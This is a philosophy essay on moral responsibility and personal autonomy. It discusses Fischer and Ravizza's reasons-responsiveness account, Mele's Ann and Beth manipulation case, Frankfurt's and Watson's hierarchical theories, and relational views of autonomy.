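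Fischer dismisses involuntary alternatives as insufficiently "robust". William Rowe objects that this makes only voluntary alternatives count by definition, and R. Jay Wallace also suspects that the move is ad hoc. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) replies that philosophers must sometimes rely on considered judgements, and that he has in any case given an argument, which compares Jones with no alternatives to Jones with a "flicker", an involuntary alternative. The second reply is better, because readers can judge for themselves whether adding the flicker makes a difference. The comparison doesn't assume that it makes none, and readers who think it does make a difference can reject Fischer's conclusion.

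### The mechanism and its response to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a mechanism that is his own and moderately reasons-responsive.

They use "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or electronic stimulation of the brain. They assess the mechanism because the agent himself would fail the test. With the device in his head, Jones would have voted for Gore whatever reasons he had, but his deliberation was sensitive to reasons. To test it, we hold that kind of process fixed, imagine that Jones has a good reason to vote for Bush, and ask whether he would do so if the device did not intervene.

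The result can depend on how one sorts processes into kinds. Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases, and deliberation is clearly different from brain stimulation. It is less clear whether calm and terrified deliberation are one mechanism or two. McKenna, Nelkin and others have developed accounts based on the agent's own capacities, partly because they are dissatisfied with talk of mechanisms.

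The account must also specify how responsive the mechanism must be. A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. If responsibility required this, most wrongdoers would not be responsible, because they ignore sufficient reasons to behave better. A weakly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to do otherwise for at least one possible reason. Fischer and Ravizza at first treated weak responsiveness as enough, but Whiteley argued that it was too little. Fischer and Ravizza later illustrated the problem with a basketball fan who would refuse to buy a ticket for $1,000 but would buy the same ticket for $2,000. She responds to one reason against buying, but in a way that suggests she does not understand what makes it a reason.

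Moderate reasons-responsiveness lies between the two, and it sets different standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them:

- Receptivity, the recognition of reasons, must be regular. The agent's judgements must form an understandable pattern, so that if she counts one price as too high, she also counts every higher price as too high. The pattern must include some moral reasons.
- Reactivity, acting on the reasons one recognises, may be weak. There need be only some possible situation in which the mechanism would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

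The lower standard for reactivity allows for weakness of will. Someone who eats the cake she had resolved to refuse fails to control herself in the everyday sense, but she still has guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza defend this standard by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism reacts to one incentive to do otherwise, it can react to any.

Mele tested that claim with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's persuasion and incentives. He misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires even more than going out, so if his house had caught fire on the wedding day, he would have left and attended the wedding. Fred therefore seems to meet the conditions for moderate reasons-responsiveness, but Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home, assuming he is not responsible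 for his phobia.

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible but are not inclined to blame him. Responsibility does not entail blameworthiness, and they think Fred differs in an important way from someone whose urge is genuinely irresistible. But if his ability to react to a fire shows that he could have reacted to the wedding, it is unclear why he is not to blame for missing it. If he is not to blame because he could hardly have reacted to the wedding, blame requires more than guidance control.

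The trouble seems to be that reactivity comes in degrees. A man who once jumped a wide ditch while fleeing a bull may be unable to jump it on an ordinary walk. By Shepherd's proposed measure, Fred's success rate at leaving the house is close to zero. In 2006 Fischer said he was open to a stricter condition, as Mele had suggested, under which reacting to something as extreme as a fire may not show enough responsiveness. That condition fits Fred better, but Fischer does not say how strong an urge must be before it removes responsibility.

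### Control over consequences

People are responsible for results as well as for actions. As van de Poel and Sand explain, Fischer and Ravizza add a condition for results that could come about in several ways, such as the death of a mayor. The agent's movement must come from his own reasons-responsive mechanism, and the result must also be sensitive to that movement. The test for this sensitivity holds fixed how the result actually came about and leaves out possible causes that never operated. In a case Whiteley discusses, Sam shoots the mayor while an implanted device is ready to make him do it. With the idle device left out, the mayor's death depends on what Sam does.

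In another of her cases, John, a strong swimmer, sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to save her. The child drowns one second later. John may be responsible for not trying to save her, but he is not responsible for failing to save her, because he could not have reached her in time. Fischer and Ravizza at first took such cases to show that responsibility for omissions, unlike responsibility for actions, requires the power to do otherwise. Fischer has since extended guidance control to cover omissions.

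The condition on results has a problem when several people act independently. In Gunnar Björnsson's example, three people who are unaware of one another each pour some of a substance into a lake, and any two of the three amounts are enough to poison it. If one of them had held back, the other two would have poisoned it anyway, so by this condition none of them is responsible for the poisoned lake. Van de Poel and Sand propose a weaker condition, that the person's act makes a difference in at least one possible scenario. Each of the three meets it, because her amount would have been decisive if only one of the others had acted. They suspect that this condition may be too weak, and it seems to be, because someone who pours in the same amount a week after the fish have died also meets it. Her amount would have been decisive if only one person had come before her.

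### Owning the mechanism

A mechanism can respond to reasons without being the agent's own, for example if someone secretly installs it by manipulating her brain. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the agent to own the mechanism, which she does by taking responsibility for it. She does not have to do this afresh for every action. Typically in the course of her upbringing, she comes to see herself in a certain way when she acts from mechanisms of that kind. There are three conditions:

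1. She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes for how she exercises this agency in certain contexts.
3. She bases this view of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

The second condition can make the account look circular, as if it explained responsibility in terms of itself. Fischer and Ravizza adopt the working hypothesis that to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of the reactive attitudes. On that hypothesis, someone is responsible only if she has guidance control, she has guidance control only if she owns her mechanism, and she owns her mechanism only if she believes that she is responsible.

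The best reply is that believing oneself responsible is different from being responsible. Responsibility appears in the condition only as part of what the agent believes, and a person may have that belief without meeting the other conditions. Fischer also separates the concept of responsibility from the conditions under which it applies. He explains the concept through the reactive attitudes and uses the ownership conditions to help determine who is responsible. Similarly, the rules of tag are not circular just because a child may become a fair target partly by taking herself to be playing.

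A difficulty remains with the third condition. On this account, a child cannot be a fair target until she sees herself as one, so when she first comes to believe that she is, her evidence cannot be that she already was. But she may have other evidence, since her parents and teachers treat her as someone who can answer for what she does, and she finds that she can do what they ask. She may therefore have good grounds for accepting the role, much as a child whom others have invited to play has good grounds for thinking that she is in the game.

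Even if the second condition is not circular, it may be false. Mele imagined Phil, a philosopher who has become convinced that determinism is true and that nobody is morally responsible. Phil still deliberates, cares about other people's pain and acts accordingly. In 2000, Fischer and Ravizza held that he is not responsible. They compared him to an addict who gives in because he knows resistance is futile, and to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. But unlike the sailor, who is right that he cannot steer the boat, Phil correctly believes that his choices have effects. It would be surprising if Phil could escape blame for lying merely by accepting an argument about determinism.

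Fischer later acknowledged this difference and said he was willing to consider dropping the second condition. That would also remove the apparent circularity, since only the second condition mentions the reactive attitudes. He concedes that the remaining two would not capture the ordinary idea of taking responsibility. It is also unclear whether they would exclude a manipulated agent who has an implanted mechanism but rightly believes that her choices have effects.

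### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

A driver who is too drunk to respond to reasons hits a cyclist. He lacks guidance control then, but he seems responsible if he chose to get drunk, and not if someone secretly spiked his lemonade. Fischer and Ravizza explain such differences by tracing responsibility back to an earlier time when the person had guidance control. The driver who chose to get drunk had it when he made that choice. They would treat a phobia or addiction the same way if the person were responsible for acquiring it. They also discuss Betty, a deep sleeper who fails to mow the lawn by nine o'clock. Lying asleep is not an action, but it may be a consequence of something she did, such as setting her alarm for half past nine.

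Tracing can also reach back to the formation of character. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes an argument about a man whose character and motives made a decision inevitable. On this argument, his accountability for the decision depends on whether he was responsible for becoming that sort of person.

Tracing preserves the control principle, because it leads back to something the agent did control. But an earlier choice is not enough by itself. Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent controls a particular consequence of an act only if it is reasonable to expect him to believe that it will or may follow. The driver meets this requirement if he had reason to expect that he might drive home drunk. The requirement is much harder to meet when the consequence is a character trait. A boy of fourteen who copies a sarcastic friend has little reason to expect that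 this will make him a cold husband at forty.

Michael Bratman objects that tracing does not show that responsibility is always historical. At most, he says, the past can make up for something missing at the time of action. Fischer and Ravizza concede that their examples are not decisive, but find it odd that history should matter only when the agent is unresponsive to reasons. Bratman's view seems less odd if the past is a substitute for control, since someone who has control when she acts may not need a substitute.

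### Responsibility without voluntary control

Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires voluntary control, even control exercised earlier. In "Involuntary Sins" (1985), Robert Adams argued that people can be blameworthy for states of mind they did not choose, such as unjustified anger or ingratitude. The clerk who cannot stop being angry with an insulting customer has some excuse. But if he is just as angry with a polite customer, that customer could reasonably resent it, even if the clerk did nothing to cultivate the anger and cannot get rid of it at will.

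Angela Smith gives the example of forgetting a friend's birthday. Forgetting is not something one can do for a reason. But as Radoilska explains, on Smith's view a person is accountable for it when it indicates that she does not consider her friend's feelings important enough, even if she has never put that judgement into words. If she forgot because of a concussion, the lapse would not express that judgement, and resentment would be out of place.

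According to Pamela Hieronymi, we are responsible for our attitudes because they embody our answers to questions. Someone who believes that the butler did it has settled for herself whether he did. She is therefore answerable for the belief, and others can ask for her reasons, even though she cannot adopt or drop it at will as she can raise or lower her arm.

George Sher's cases are harder to explain in these ways. In one, a woman leaves her dog in a car on a hot day, then forgets about it while her children tell her about some trouble they have been in. Her forgetting is involuntary, and it need not express a judgement that the dog does not matter. Tracing her responsibility back to the decision to leave the dog may not help either, because leaving it for a few minutes could have been reasonable. Sher thinks that people can be responsible for lapses like this, and argues that responsibility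 does not require awareness of what one is doing. But one could instead conclude that she is not to blame if nothing gave her a fair chance to remember. The case supports Sher's view only if the judgement that she is responsible is more secure than the principle it contradicts.

Douglas Portmore argues that cases like the forgotten birthday do involve the relevant kind of control. According to Radoilska, he points out that attitudes such as taking a friend for granted are receptive and reactive to reasons. A person may form, keep or abandon such an attitude in the light of new considerations, including her friend's resentment. She may be unable to change it at will or quickly. But Portmore thinks responsiveness to reasons is also what matters in voluntary choices and actions, so we need not look for any further kind of control.

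This reply fits well with Fischer and Ravizza's account. Its disagreement with Smith is substantive, because the two views can give different verdicts. Suppose a man's contempt for his neighbours expresses his judgement of them, and no evidence could change it. On Smith's view, at least as Radoilska describes it, he is accountable for the contempt because it expresses his judgement. On Portmore's view, the contempt is outside his control, though he might be responsible for an earlier failure to correct it. The verdict may also depend on the kind of responsibility at issue. His contempt shows how he regards his neighbours, which is enough to attribute it to him, but it seems less fair to sanction him for an attitude he cannot change.

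Portmore's version of the control principle excludes some cases, so it is not true merely by definition, as it would be if "control" meant whatever relation makes someone responsible.

### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand argue that responsibility sometimes comes before control. They mean forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see to it that something happens.

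Others can normally assign someone such a responsibility only if she already has some control. She must know of a feasible way to bring about the result, and be able to monitor the process and intervene so that it succeeds under normal circumstances. The director of a bus company can be responsible for passengers' safety in this sense because he can make sure that the company hires qualified drivers and inspects its vehicles. He need not be able to prevent every accident, such as one caused by a storm.

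A person may take on a responsibility of this kind before she has the control it requires. In van de Poel and Sand's example, a resident worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so others could not reasonably make her responsible for road safety there. But if the authorities fail to act, she may take on the responsibility, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council to gain the control she needs. Taking it on can be reasonable if she has good reason to believe she can learn what would work and become able to bring it about. Van de Poel and Sand compare taking on a responsibility to making a promise, which also creates a new obligation and may be unwise if it conflicts with existing ones.

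They connect this case with Fischer and Ravizza's view that people must take responsibility for their mechanisms before they can have guidance control. But the resident still has to acquire control over the traffic, because her commitment does not itself give her any.

Her case is also consistent with the form of the control principle that van de Poel and Sand prefer, since that concerns blame. If she does all she reasonably can and loses the election, she is not to blame for the dangerous roads. If she gives up after a week for no good reason, others may blame her for giving up, but she could control that from the start.

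## Whether autonomy is more than self-control

A person who always does what she judges best may seem to govern herself as fully as anyone could. Mele (1995), in *Autonomous Agents*, argues that she may still lack autonomy. By self-control he means the opposite of weakness of will, and he imagines someone who has it perfectly. Das (2018), in *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*, sets out the four dimensions of this perfection:

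- Range: her self-control extends to her actions, beliefs, emotions, reasoning and values.
- Object: she uses it only to support judgements, values and principles that she does not hold through weakness of will.
- Frequency: she uses it whenever, on reflection, she thinks it appropriate.
- Effectiveness: it always achieves what she means it to achieve, and not by luck.

Aristotle identified the self that exercises self-control with reason. Mele identifies it with the whole person, so a person's judgements about what is best may rest on what she loves and enjoys. Someone who masters her fear of flying so that she can visit her sister can be as self-controlled as someone who keeps to a budget.

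Even perfect self-control only brings a person's conduct and attitudes into line with standards she already has. If someone else secretly implanted those standards, it will make her conform to them fully.

### Ann and Beth

In Mele's best-known case, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy. She has thought hard about her priorities over many years, likes her life, and believes long days at the office would ruin it. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but has failed to persuade her by ordinary means. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann. When she reflects critically on her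 new way of life, she fully supports it, just as Ann supports hers.

Suppose both women are also ideally self-controlled. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, at least with respect to the values that now keep her at her desk. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) agrees that such "psychological twins" differ in autonomy. If they do, autonomy must depend on something besides an agent's present state of mind.

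Das argues, against Mele, that an ideally self-controlled person cannot lack autonomy. She says that even holding back one's anger in public requires a power of one's own. But Mele distinguishes between developing an attitude autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous about its influence on one's conduct. Beth can decide whether to act on her love of philosophy this evening, so she may have the last kind of autonomy even though she had no part in developing that love. Das's argument does not show that Beth has the other two kinds.

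One could also doubt that the case reveals anything about Beth as she is now. The dean wronged her and she did not control the change, but she might still govern herself now as well as Ann does. We can set the wrong aside by imagining a third philosopher whose values change in exactly the same way because of a small stroke. Her case seems less clear than Beth's, which suggests that disapproval of the dean explains part of the usual reaction to Beth's case. It probably does not explain all of it, since the third philosopher's family could reasonably wonder whether it is really she who wants to work every weekend.

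### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a theory on which only the structure of a person's present attitudes matters. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Suppose an addict has two first-order desires, one to take heroin and one to stay clean. He also wants the desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He acts on the desire he wants to act on if that desire moves him to stay clean, but not if the craving moves him to take heroin.

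A second addict might have an equally strong craving, be glad of it, and try to revive it if it faded. This willing addict acts on the desire he wants to act on, although he could not have resisted it. A doctor who treats both men might want to feel the craving in order to understand them, without wanting it to make him take the drug. The doctor would then have a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition in favour of taking the drug.

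Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but he later applied this picture to autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a strict theory of this type implies that an addict with no objection to his addiction is autonomous. The theory therefore adds endorsement to self-control. Endorsement need not be a kind of control, because the willing addict's craving would have made him take the drug whether or not he endorsed it.

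Gerald Dworkin's version adds a kind of control. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, quotes his definition of autonomy as a capacity "to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences, desires, wishes", and to accept these or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Someone with this capacity has at least some control over her motives. Dworkin also requires "procedural independence", meaning that her choices must come about without coercion, manipulation and the like. Beth fails this condition, but only because it explicitly rules out manipulation. In less obvious cases, such as advertising or strict religious schooling, we would first need to know what makes an influence manipulative. If manipulative influences are defined as those that undermine autonomy, the definition of autonomy is circular.

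Gary Watson raised a different problem for Frankfurt in his 1975 paper "Free Agency". A second-order volition is itself just a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the agent's own standpoint when the craving does not. Suppose that the first addict wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean only because his father nagged him into it, and that he resents this. We might look for a third-order desire to find out where he stands, but he could be estranged from that one too. The same question arises at every level, and it seems arbitrary to stop at any of them.

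Watson proposed that an agent's standpoint consists of her values, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing. He argued that when people deliberate, they usually ask which action is best, not which desire they would like to be moved by. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She sees no value in doing it, and this is enough to make the urge alien to her, even if she has no further desire about the urge.

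This avoids the regress by appealing to a different kind of attitude, but a person can be estranged from her value judgements too. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may still find himself judging that he ought not to dance, and regard the judgement as a relic of his childhood. Watson's theory also makes autonomy little more than self-control, because someone whose values move her to act is nearly the same as someone who acts as she judges best, which Beth does.

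Frankfurt replied in a 1987 paper by comparing commitment to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer can stop checking without being arbitrary, because she expects further checks to give the same result. Similarly, a person can commit herself to a desire without reservation, expecting that further reflection would not change her mind. Frankfurt later added that she must be satisfied with the desire, meaning that she has no inclination to change. Since this satisfaction is only the absence of an inclination, it does not need a further attitude to endorse it.

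This does stop the regress. But the comparison with arithmetic is weaker on the question of authority. Repeated checks on a sum are evidence that the sum is right, while repeated reflection from the same implanted values would show only that the values are stable. Beth is as wholehearted as Ann. Frankfurt was willing to accept this kind of consequence. In passages about moral responsibility that Mele quotes in his 2025 paper, *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt says that as long as someone's attitudes are well integrated, "it makes no difference" how the person acquired them.

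David Shoemaker tries to exclude mind-controlled agents without appealing to their past, by suggesting that they cannot critically examine or alter their implanted attitudes. Weimer answers that a manipulator can leave his victim able to reflect but place the new values at the centre of her identity, as happened to Beth, so that she uses them to judge everything else.

### How the agent came by her values

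Historical theories hold that the autonomy of an attitude depends on how it developed and not only on the agent's present psychological structure. In 1991 John Christman proposed, as Weimer summarises him, that an attitude is autonomous if the agent approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and this approval was not due to irrationality or lack of self-awareness. Before she was brainwashed, Beth would not have approved of the brainwashing. Christman later required instead that the agent would not feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on it thoroughly in light of its history. Weimer objects that her reaction would depend on her present attitudes. If someone told Beth what the dean had done, she might be grateful, because by Ann's standards he has improved her.

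Mele asks instead whether the agent acquired the attitude in a way that bypassed her own control. He calls her "compelled*" to have an attitude, with an asterisk to mark a technical sense, if the following conditions hold:

1. She came to have the attitude in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. These include the ability to assess her values rationally and to identify with values on the basis of informed, critical reflection.
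2. As a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would enable her to shed it, and those conditions will not come about in any other way.
3. She did not arrange or perform the bypassing herself.
4. She neither has nor previously had attitudes that would support her identifying with it, leaving aside any that are themselves practically unsheddable products of bypassing she did not ask for.

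Beth seems to meet all four conditions. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a lasting disgust for cigarettes does not meet the third. A timid man who always wanted to be brave, and becomes brave after a blow to the head, does not meet the fourth.

On Mele's theory, an agent possesses an attitude autonomously only if she is not compelled* to have it. For compatibilists, he adds three conditions to ideal self-control. Das reports them as together sufficient for psychological autonomy, though not necessary:

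1. The agent has no compelled* or coercively produced motivational states.
2. Her beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about all matters that concern her.
3. She is a reliable deliberator.

The second condition matters because someone can control a person through her beliefs. A mayor whose staff forge every report she reads may have excellent values, reason well and always act as she thinks best, but her staff still determine what the city does.

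These additions relate to control in different ways. Reliable deliberation is a skill, and good information, like feedback, helps a person control outcomes. The condition about history mentions control but is not itself a kind of control, because a person can satisfy it without having shaped the value, as long as nothing bypassed her capacity to shape it.

Mele offers a further addition to libertarians, who believe that there are autonomous people and that determinism would rule autonomy out. Libertarians disagree about where in the process leading to action indeterminism must be located, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. Mele's "modest" proposal, as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism*, locates it in what comes to mind during deliberation. For example, a woman considering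 a job in another city is bound to think of the salary, but it is a matter of chance whether she remembers a miserable winter she once spent there. If she does remember it, she can decide how much it matters. The later steps, from her judgement to her action, can happen as a compatibilist would describe them.

Mele puts the chance at this early stage because people would not control everything that comes to mind even if determinism were true. Chance here therefore takes away no control that an agent would otherwise have had. Chance at the moment of decision would be more troubling. Mele pictures a tiny roulette wheel in the agent's head, where the ball landing in a segment is the agent making the corresponding decision. Even if the decision she judges best takes up most of the wheel, the ball lands there partly by luck.

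Randolph Clarke objects that views of this kind add no positive power of control and merely place compatibilist control in an indeterministic setting. Mele replies that this was his explicit strategy. He associates the added openness with "ultimate control". It means that the past and the laws of nature did not already settle the woman's decision, but it does not make her any better at carrying out her intentions or correcting her mistakes. Incompatibilists think this openness is part of what self-government requires, while compatibilists will ask why it counts as control. Mele takes neither side. He holds only that it is more credible that some human beings are autonomous, in one sense or the other, than that none are.

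### Upbringing and an agent without a past

No child chooses her first values. If a value were autonomous only when the agent had chosen it on the basis of other autonomous values, nobody could acquire a first autonomous value. This regress is like the one Watson found in Frankfurt's account, except that it runs back in time. Mele avoids it by requiring only that a person did not acquire her values in certain ways, not that she created them.

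An ordinary upbringing usually makes use of whatever capacities a child has. A girl whose parents tell her to share her toys may find that when she does, other children come back to play. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele describes a small boy who learns from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusts it. In doing so, the boy has some control over his values, although he is not yet morally responsible for anything.

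It is less clear whether people are compelled* to have the attitudes they form in infancy. Before a child can assess anything, she has no capacity that an influence could bypass. If her attitudes therefore don't meet the first condition for being compelled*, the account won't count the victim of a manipulator who starts early enough as compelled*. In a case of Mele's, quoted by Garnett (2015), such a manipulator designs a zygote to become an ideally self-controlled man. If her attitudes do meet the condition, many people may be compelled* to have some of their deepest attitudes. An adult could reply that she has since found good reasons for these attitudes, and so has other attitudes that support them. But those other attitudes may have grown out of the same early influences.

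Mele also considers Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can shed any of her values, much as ordinary people can refrain from acting on resistible desires. Mele thinks that if she can do this instantly, she could possess her values autonomously from her first moment. If Athena is possible, then autonomy does not require a past, but Mele does not insist that she is possible. On Donald Davidson's view of how thoughts get their content, someone who came into existence in this way would at first have no thoughts.

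Now suppose that Athena cannot shed her values. She still does not seem to be compelled* to have them, because acquiring them did not bypass any capacity she already had. Yet she has had no more say in her values than Beth had in her new ones. Athena therefore shares Beth's problem if the problem is having had no say, but not if it is that the dean took away values Beth had worked out for herself. Both are true of Beth, so we cannot tell from the story of Ann and Beth which one matters.

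### Keeping a value

Even if a person acquires an attitude autonomously, she may later lose control of it. In an example of Mele's, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience directly. The experiment proves more dangerous than she expected. She judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin, but by then she cannot.

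In 1993 Mele proposed a condition that covers this case. An agent autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it, or cannot shed it but does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Weimer points out that Mele left this condition out of his later theory. Alice's desire did not come about by bypassing her control, so she is not compelled* to have it, and nothing else in the theory implies that she possesses it non-autonomously. The case shows that autonomy depends on more than a value's origins, but it does not refute Mele's sufficient conditions for autonomy, because an ideally self-controlled person would get rid of the desire.

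Weimer argues that requiring people to be able to shed their values would be too strict. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than take his stand, and his inability to give up his convictions hardly shows that they were not his own. But Mele's condition of 1993 is too lenient. Weimer imagines a second addict with great willpower and good rehabilitation programmes within reach. She could give up heroin if she judged it best to do so, but she will never make that judgement, because the drug prevents her from thinking rationally about whether to stop. Weimer therefore proposes two conditions for maintaining an attitude autonomously:

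1. If troubling or unexpected evidence shows a need to reconsider the attitude, the agent is both inclined and able to review it rationally.
2. She is able to shed it if the review leads her to judge rationally that this would be best.

Alice fails the second condition and the other addict fails the first. Luther could meet both, since he may never have encountered evidence that should have changed his mind. But suppose that the night before his speech, someone had given him reliable evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were recent forgeries. Weimer thinks that if Luther had been unable to take this in, we would begin to doubt that he was autonomous with respect to his convictions.

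This addition is a kind of control. An agent can control a value she leaves alone for years if she is ready to reconsider it when necessary, much as Frankfurt's driver guides a coasting car by being ready to turn the wheel, though she is guiding her own motives. But this control is not enough for autonomy. As Weimer acknowledges, a brainwashed person may meet both conditions, so he adds a historical condition.

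Weimer also thinks that full autonomy in some part of one's life requires the capacity to act there. He discusses Mele's example of a wounded soldier who is completely paralysed and cannot communicate, but whose mind works well. Weimer holds that the soldier has lost much of his autonomy along with control over his conduct. Christman thinks that circumstances that prevent people from carrying out their plans make them less free, but not less autonomous. If autonomy includes conducting one's life and not only making up one's mind, Weimer's verdict is better. But Weimer does not require that the agent's actions succeed, so on his view a bad harvest does not make a farmer less autonomous.

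### Whether the agent can see what matters

Weimer's first condition depends on when evidence really shows that a value needs review, which he thinks is an objective matter. An agent who sets her own standard too high can therefore fail the condition without noticing. Some philosophers go further and hold that autonomy requires the capacity to recognise genuine reasons and values.

Knutzen defends a theory of this kind against what he calls formal views. Formal views do not restrict what an autonomous person may choose, and they do not require her to have any attitude or capacity that has to be described in terms of real values. Knutzen counts the views of Dworkin, Frankfurt and Christman as formal. He objects that formal views cannot account for the responsibility autonomous people have for their choices, that they treat facts and values differently for no good reason, and that they cannot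 explain why a person's autonomy gives others reason to respect her decisions.

The second objection bears on Mele's requirement of informed deliberation. If a woman drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains poison, her ignorance seems to reduce her autonomy in drinking it. Another woman might know that the glass contains poison but be unable to see that her own death would matter. On a formal view, this inability does not in itself make her less autonomous.

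A defender of formal views could reply that the difference is not arbitrary. The first woman wanted water, so her mistake led her to do something she did not want to do, while the second did exactly what she wanted. This difference matters if self-government is government by one's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in answer that many people have a general desire to do only what they really have reason to do, which a mistake about values can frustrate just as a mistake about facts can. But this answer does not apply to someone who lacks that desire, and it is natural to say that such a person still governs herself, though badly. Knutzen's own requirement is less strict than this reply may suggest, since it concerns a capacity. A person who is able to see the reasons against a choice can ignore them and still choose autonomously.

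Fischer and Ravizza made the recognition of reasons part of guidance control, so on their usage Knutzen also adds a kind of control. This kind differs from reliably doing what one intends, because someone who is blind to the value of her own health may still carry out every plan she makes. The addition does not explain the difference between Ann and Beth either, because Beth can recognise whatever reasons Ann can unless the brainwashing damaged her judgement.

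### Deference and social standing

In his dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), Knutzen discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants to see. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and she is proud to serve him. Nobody forces her, and the law does not make her his subordinate.

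For Frankfurt, a wife who defers to her husband is autonomous if she defers wholeheartedly. Dworkin also allows that she may be autonomous, because she freely chooses her subservience. This would help explain why outsiders are not entitled to rescue her as they might rescue a slave. On a historical theory, her autonomy depends partly on how she came to value deference. On Weimer's account, it also depends on whether she could reconsider if she learned, say, that her husband was gambling away their savings.

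Other philosophers think the deference itself is the problem. Paul Benson holds that autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth, and Andrea Westlund argues that it requires being prepared to answer for oneself when asked for one's reasons. If the wife can only refer such questions to her husband, she fails Westlund's test. These conditions are not obviously kinds of control. A woman with a low opinion of herself may run a farm and a household exactly as she intends, although she may be less likely to resist someone who tries to take over.

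Marina Oshana's theory is relational in a stronger sense, because it makes autonomy depend partly on a person's actual relations with other people and not only on her psychology. On Oshana's view, a contented slave lacks autonomy even if he has reflected on his life and approves of it, because his master has the power to decide how he lives.

Two wives might be equally devoted and defer to their husbands in exactly the same way. One has her own income and friends who would take her in, and her husband would accept a refusal. The other has no money and nowhere to go, and her husband would force her to obey if she refused, though she never does. If the women have the same attitudes and acquired them in the same way, a structural or historical theory need not distinguish between them. On Oshana's theory, the second woman is not autonomous, while the first may be, but only if her deference does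 not in practice give her husband the same power over her.

This addition also concerns control, but it requires that someone else lack it. The second wife may have perfect self-control and still live under her husband's power. Since he has never used that power, one could say that her autonomy is insecure rather than missing. That answer is most plausible for particular choices, such as what to cook tonight, which she may make exactly as she would if she were free to leave. It is less plausible for her life as a whole, because she can go on living as she wants only if she never wants anything he would forbid.

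## Whether autonomy and responsibility imply each other

On Oshana's theory, a wife whose husband would force her to obey is not autonomous. Suppose she tells a neighbour a spiteful lie that has nothing to do with her husband. It would be odd to excuse the lie because she lacks autonomy at home. If she is responsible for it, people can be responsible without being autonomous. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible, and about whether someone can be autonomous without being responsible.

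There are four possible relations between the two:

1. Each implies the other. Nomy Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, attributes roughly this view to Fischer and Ravizza. She reads them as assuming that the actions people perform autonomously are the same, or nearly the same, as the actions for which they are responsible.
2. Autonomy implies responsibility, but responsibility does not imply autonomy. Fischer holds this view in his chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *Companion*, and so does Knutzen.
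3. Responsibility implies autonomy, but autonomy does not imply responsibility. Michael McKenna, in *The Relationship between Autonomous and Morally Responsible Agency* (2005), reports that philosophers have usually assumed either that the two imply each other or, more cautiously, that responsibility requires autonomy. Someone who makes only the cautious assumption, and denies the converse, holds this view.
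4. Neither implies the other. McKenna argues for this, and so does Oshana, if "autonomy" means a standing condition of a person.

To decide whether autonomy and responsibility imply each other, we need to know whether someone can have one without the other. Responsibility does not imply autonomy if someone can be responsible without being autonomous, and the reverse implication fails if someone can be autonomous without being responsible.

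### Weakness of will as a test

Fischer uses weakness of will to argue that people can be responsible for acts that are not autonomous:

1. People sometimes act against what they themselves think defensible, and still act freely in the sense that moral responsibility requires.
2. People do not act autonomously when they act against what they think defensible.
3. So people can be morally responsible for acts that they do not perform autonomously.

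The first premise is plausible. Arpaly gives the example of a teacher who wants to prepare her class but reads a novel instead. Most people would say she is to blame if the class goes badly. In a later paper, which Radoilska quotes, Fischer adds that we can criticise weak-willed people as irrational. That criticism would make no sense if the teacher had been sleepwalking.

The second premise comes from a view of autonomy as guidance from within. If a person's "true self" consists of her values, she governs herself only when her values govern what she does. Fischer says only that it is not clear to him that someone who acts against her values acts autonomously, so his conclusion is tentative.

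Fischer tests the premise on a housewife who defers to her husband and believes she ought to. Suppose she goes to a concert one evening against his wishes, while still thinking it wrong to do so. Fischer doubts that we would confidently call this autonomous. Some readers may think instead that it is her first autonomous act in years. They might say that her belief in deference is not really her own, or that nobody can be autonomous in subordinating herself. Fischer recognises this tension between theories of autonomy that look at the structure of a person's attitudes and those that look at their content.

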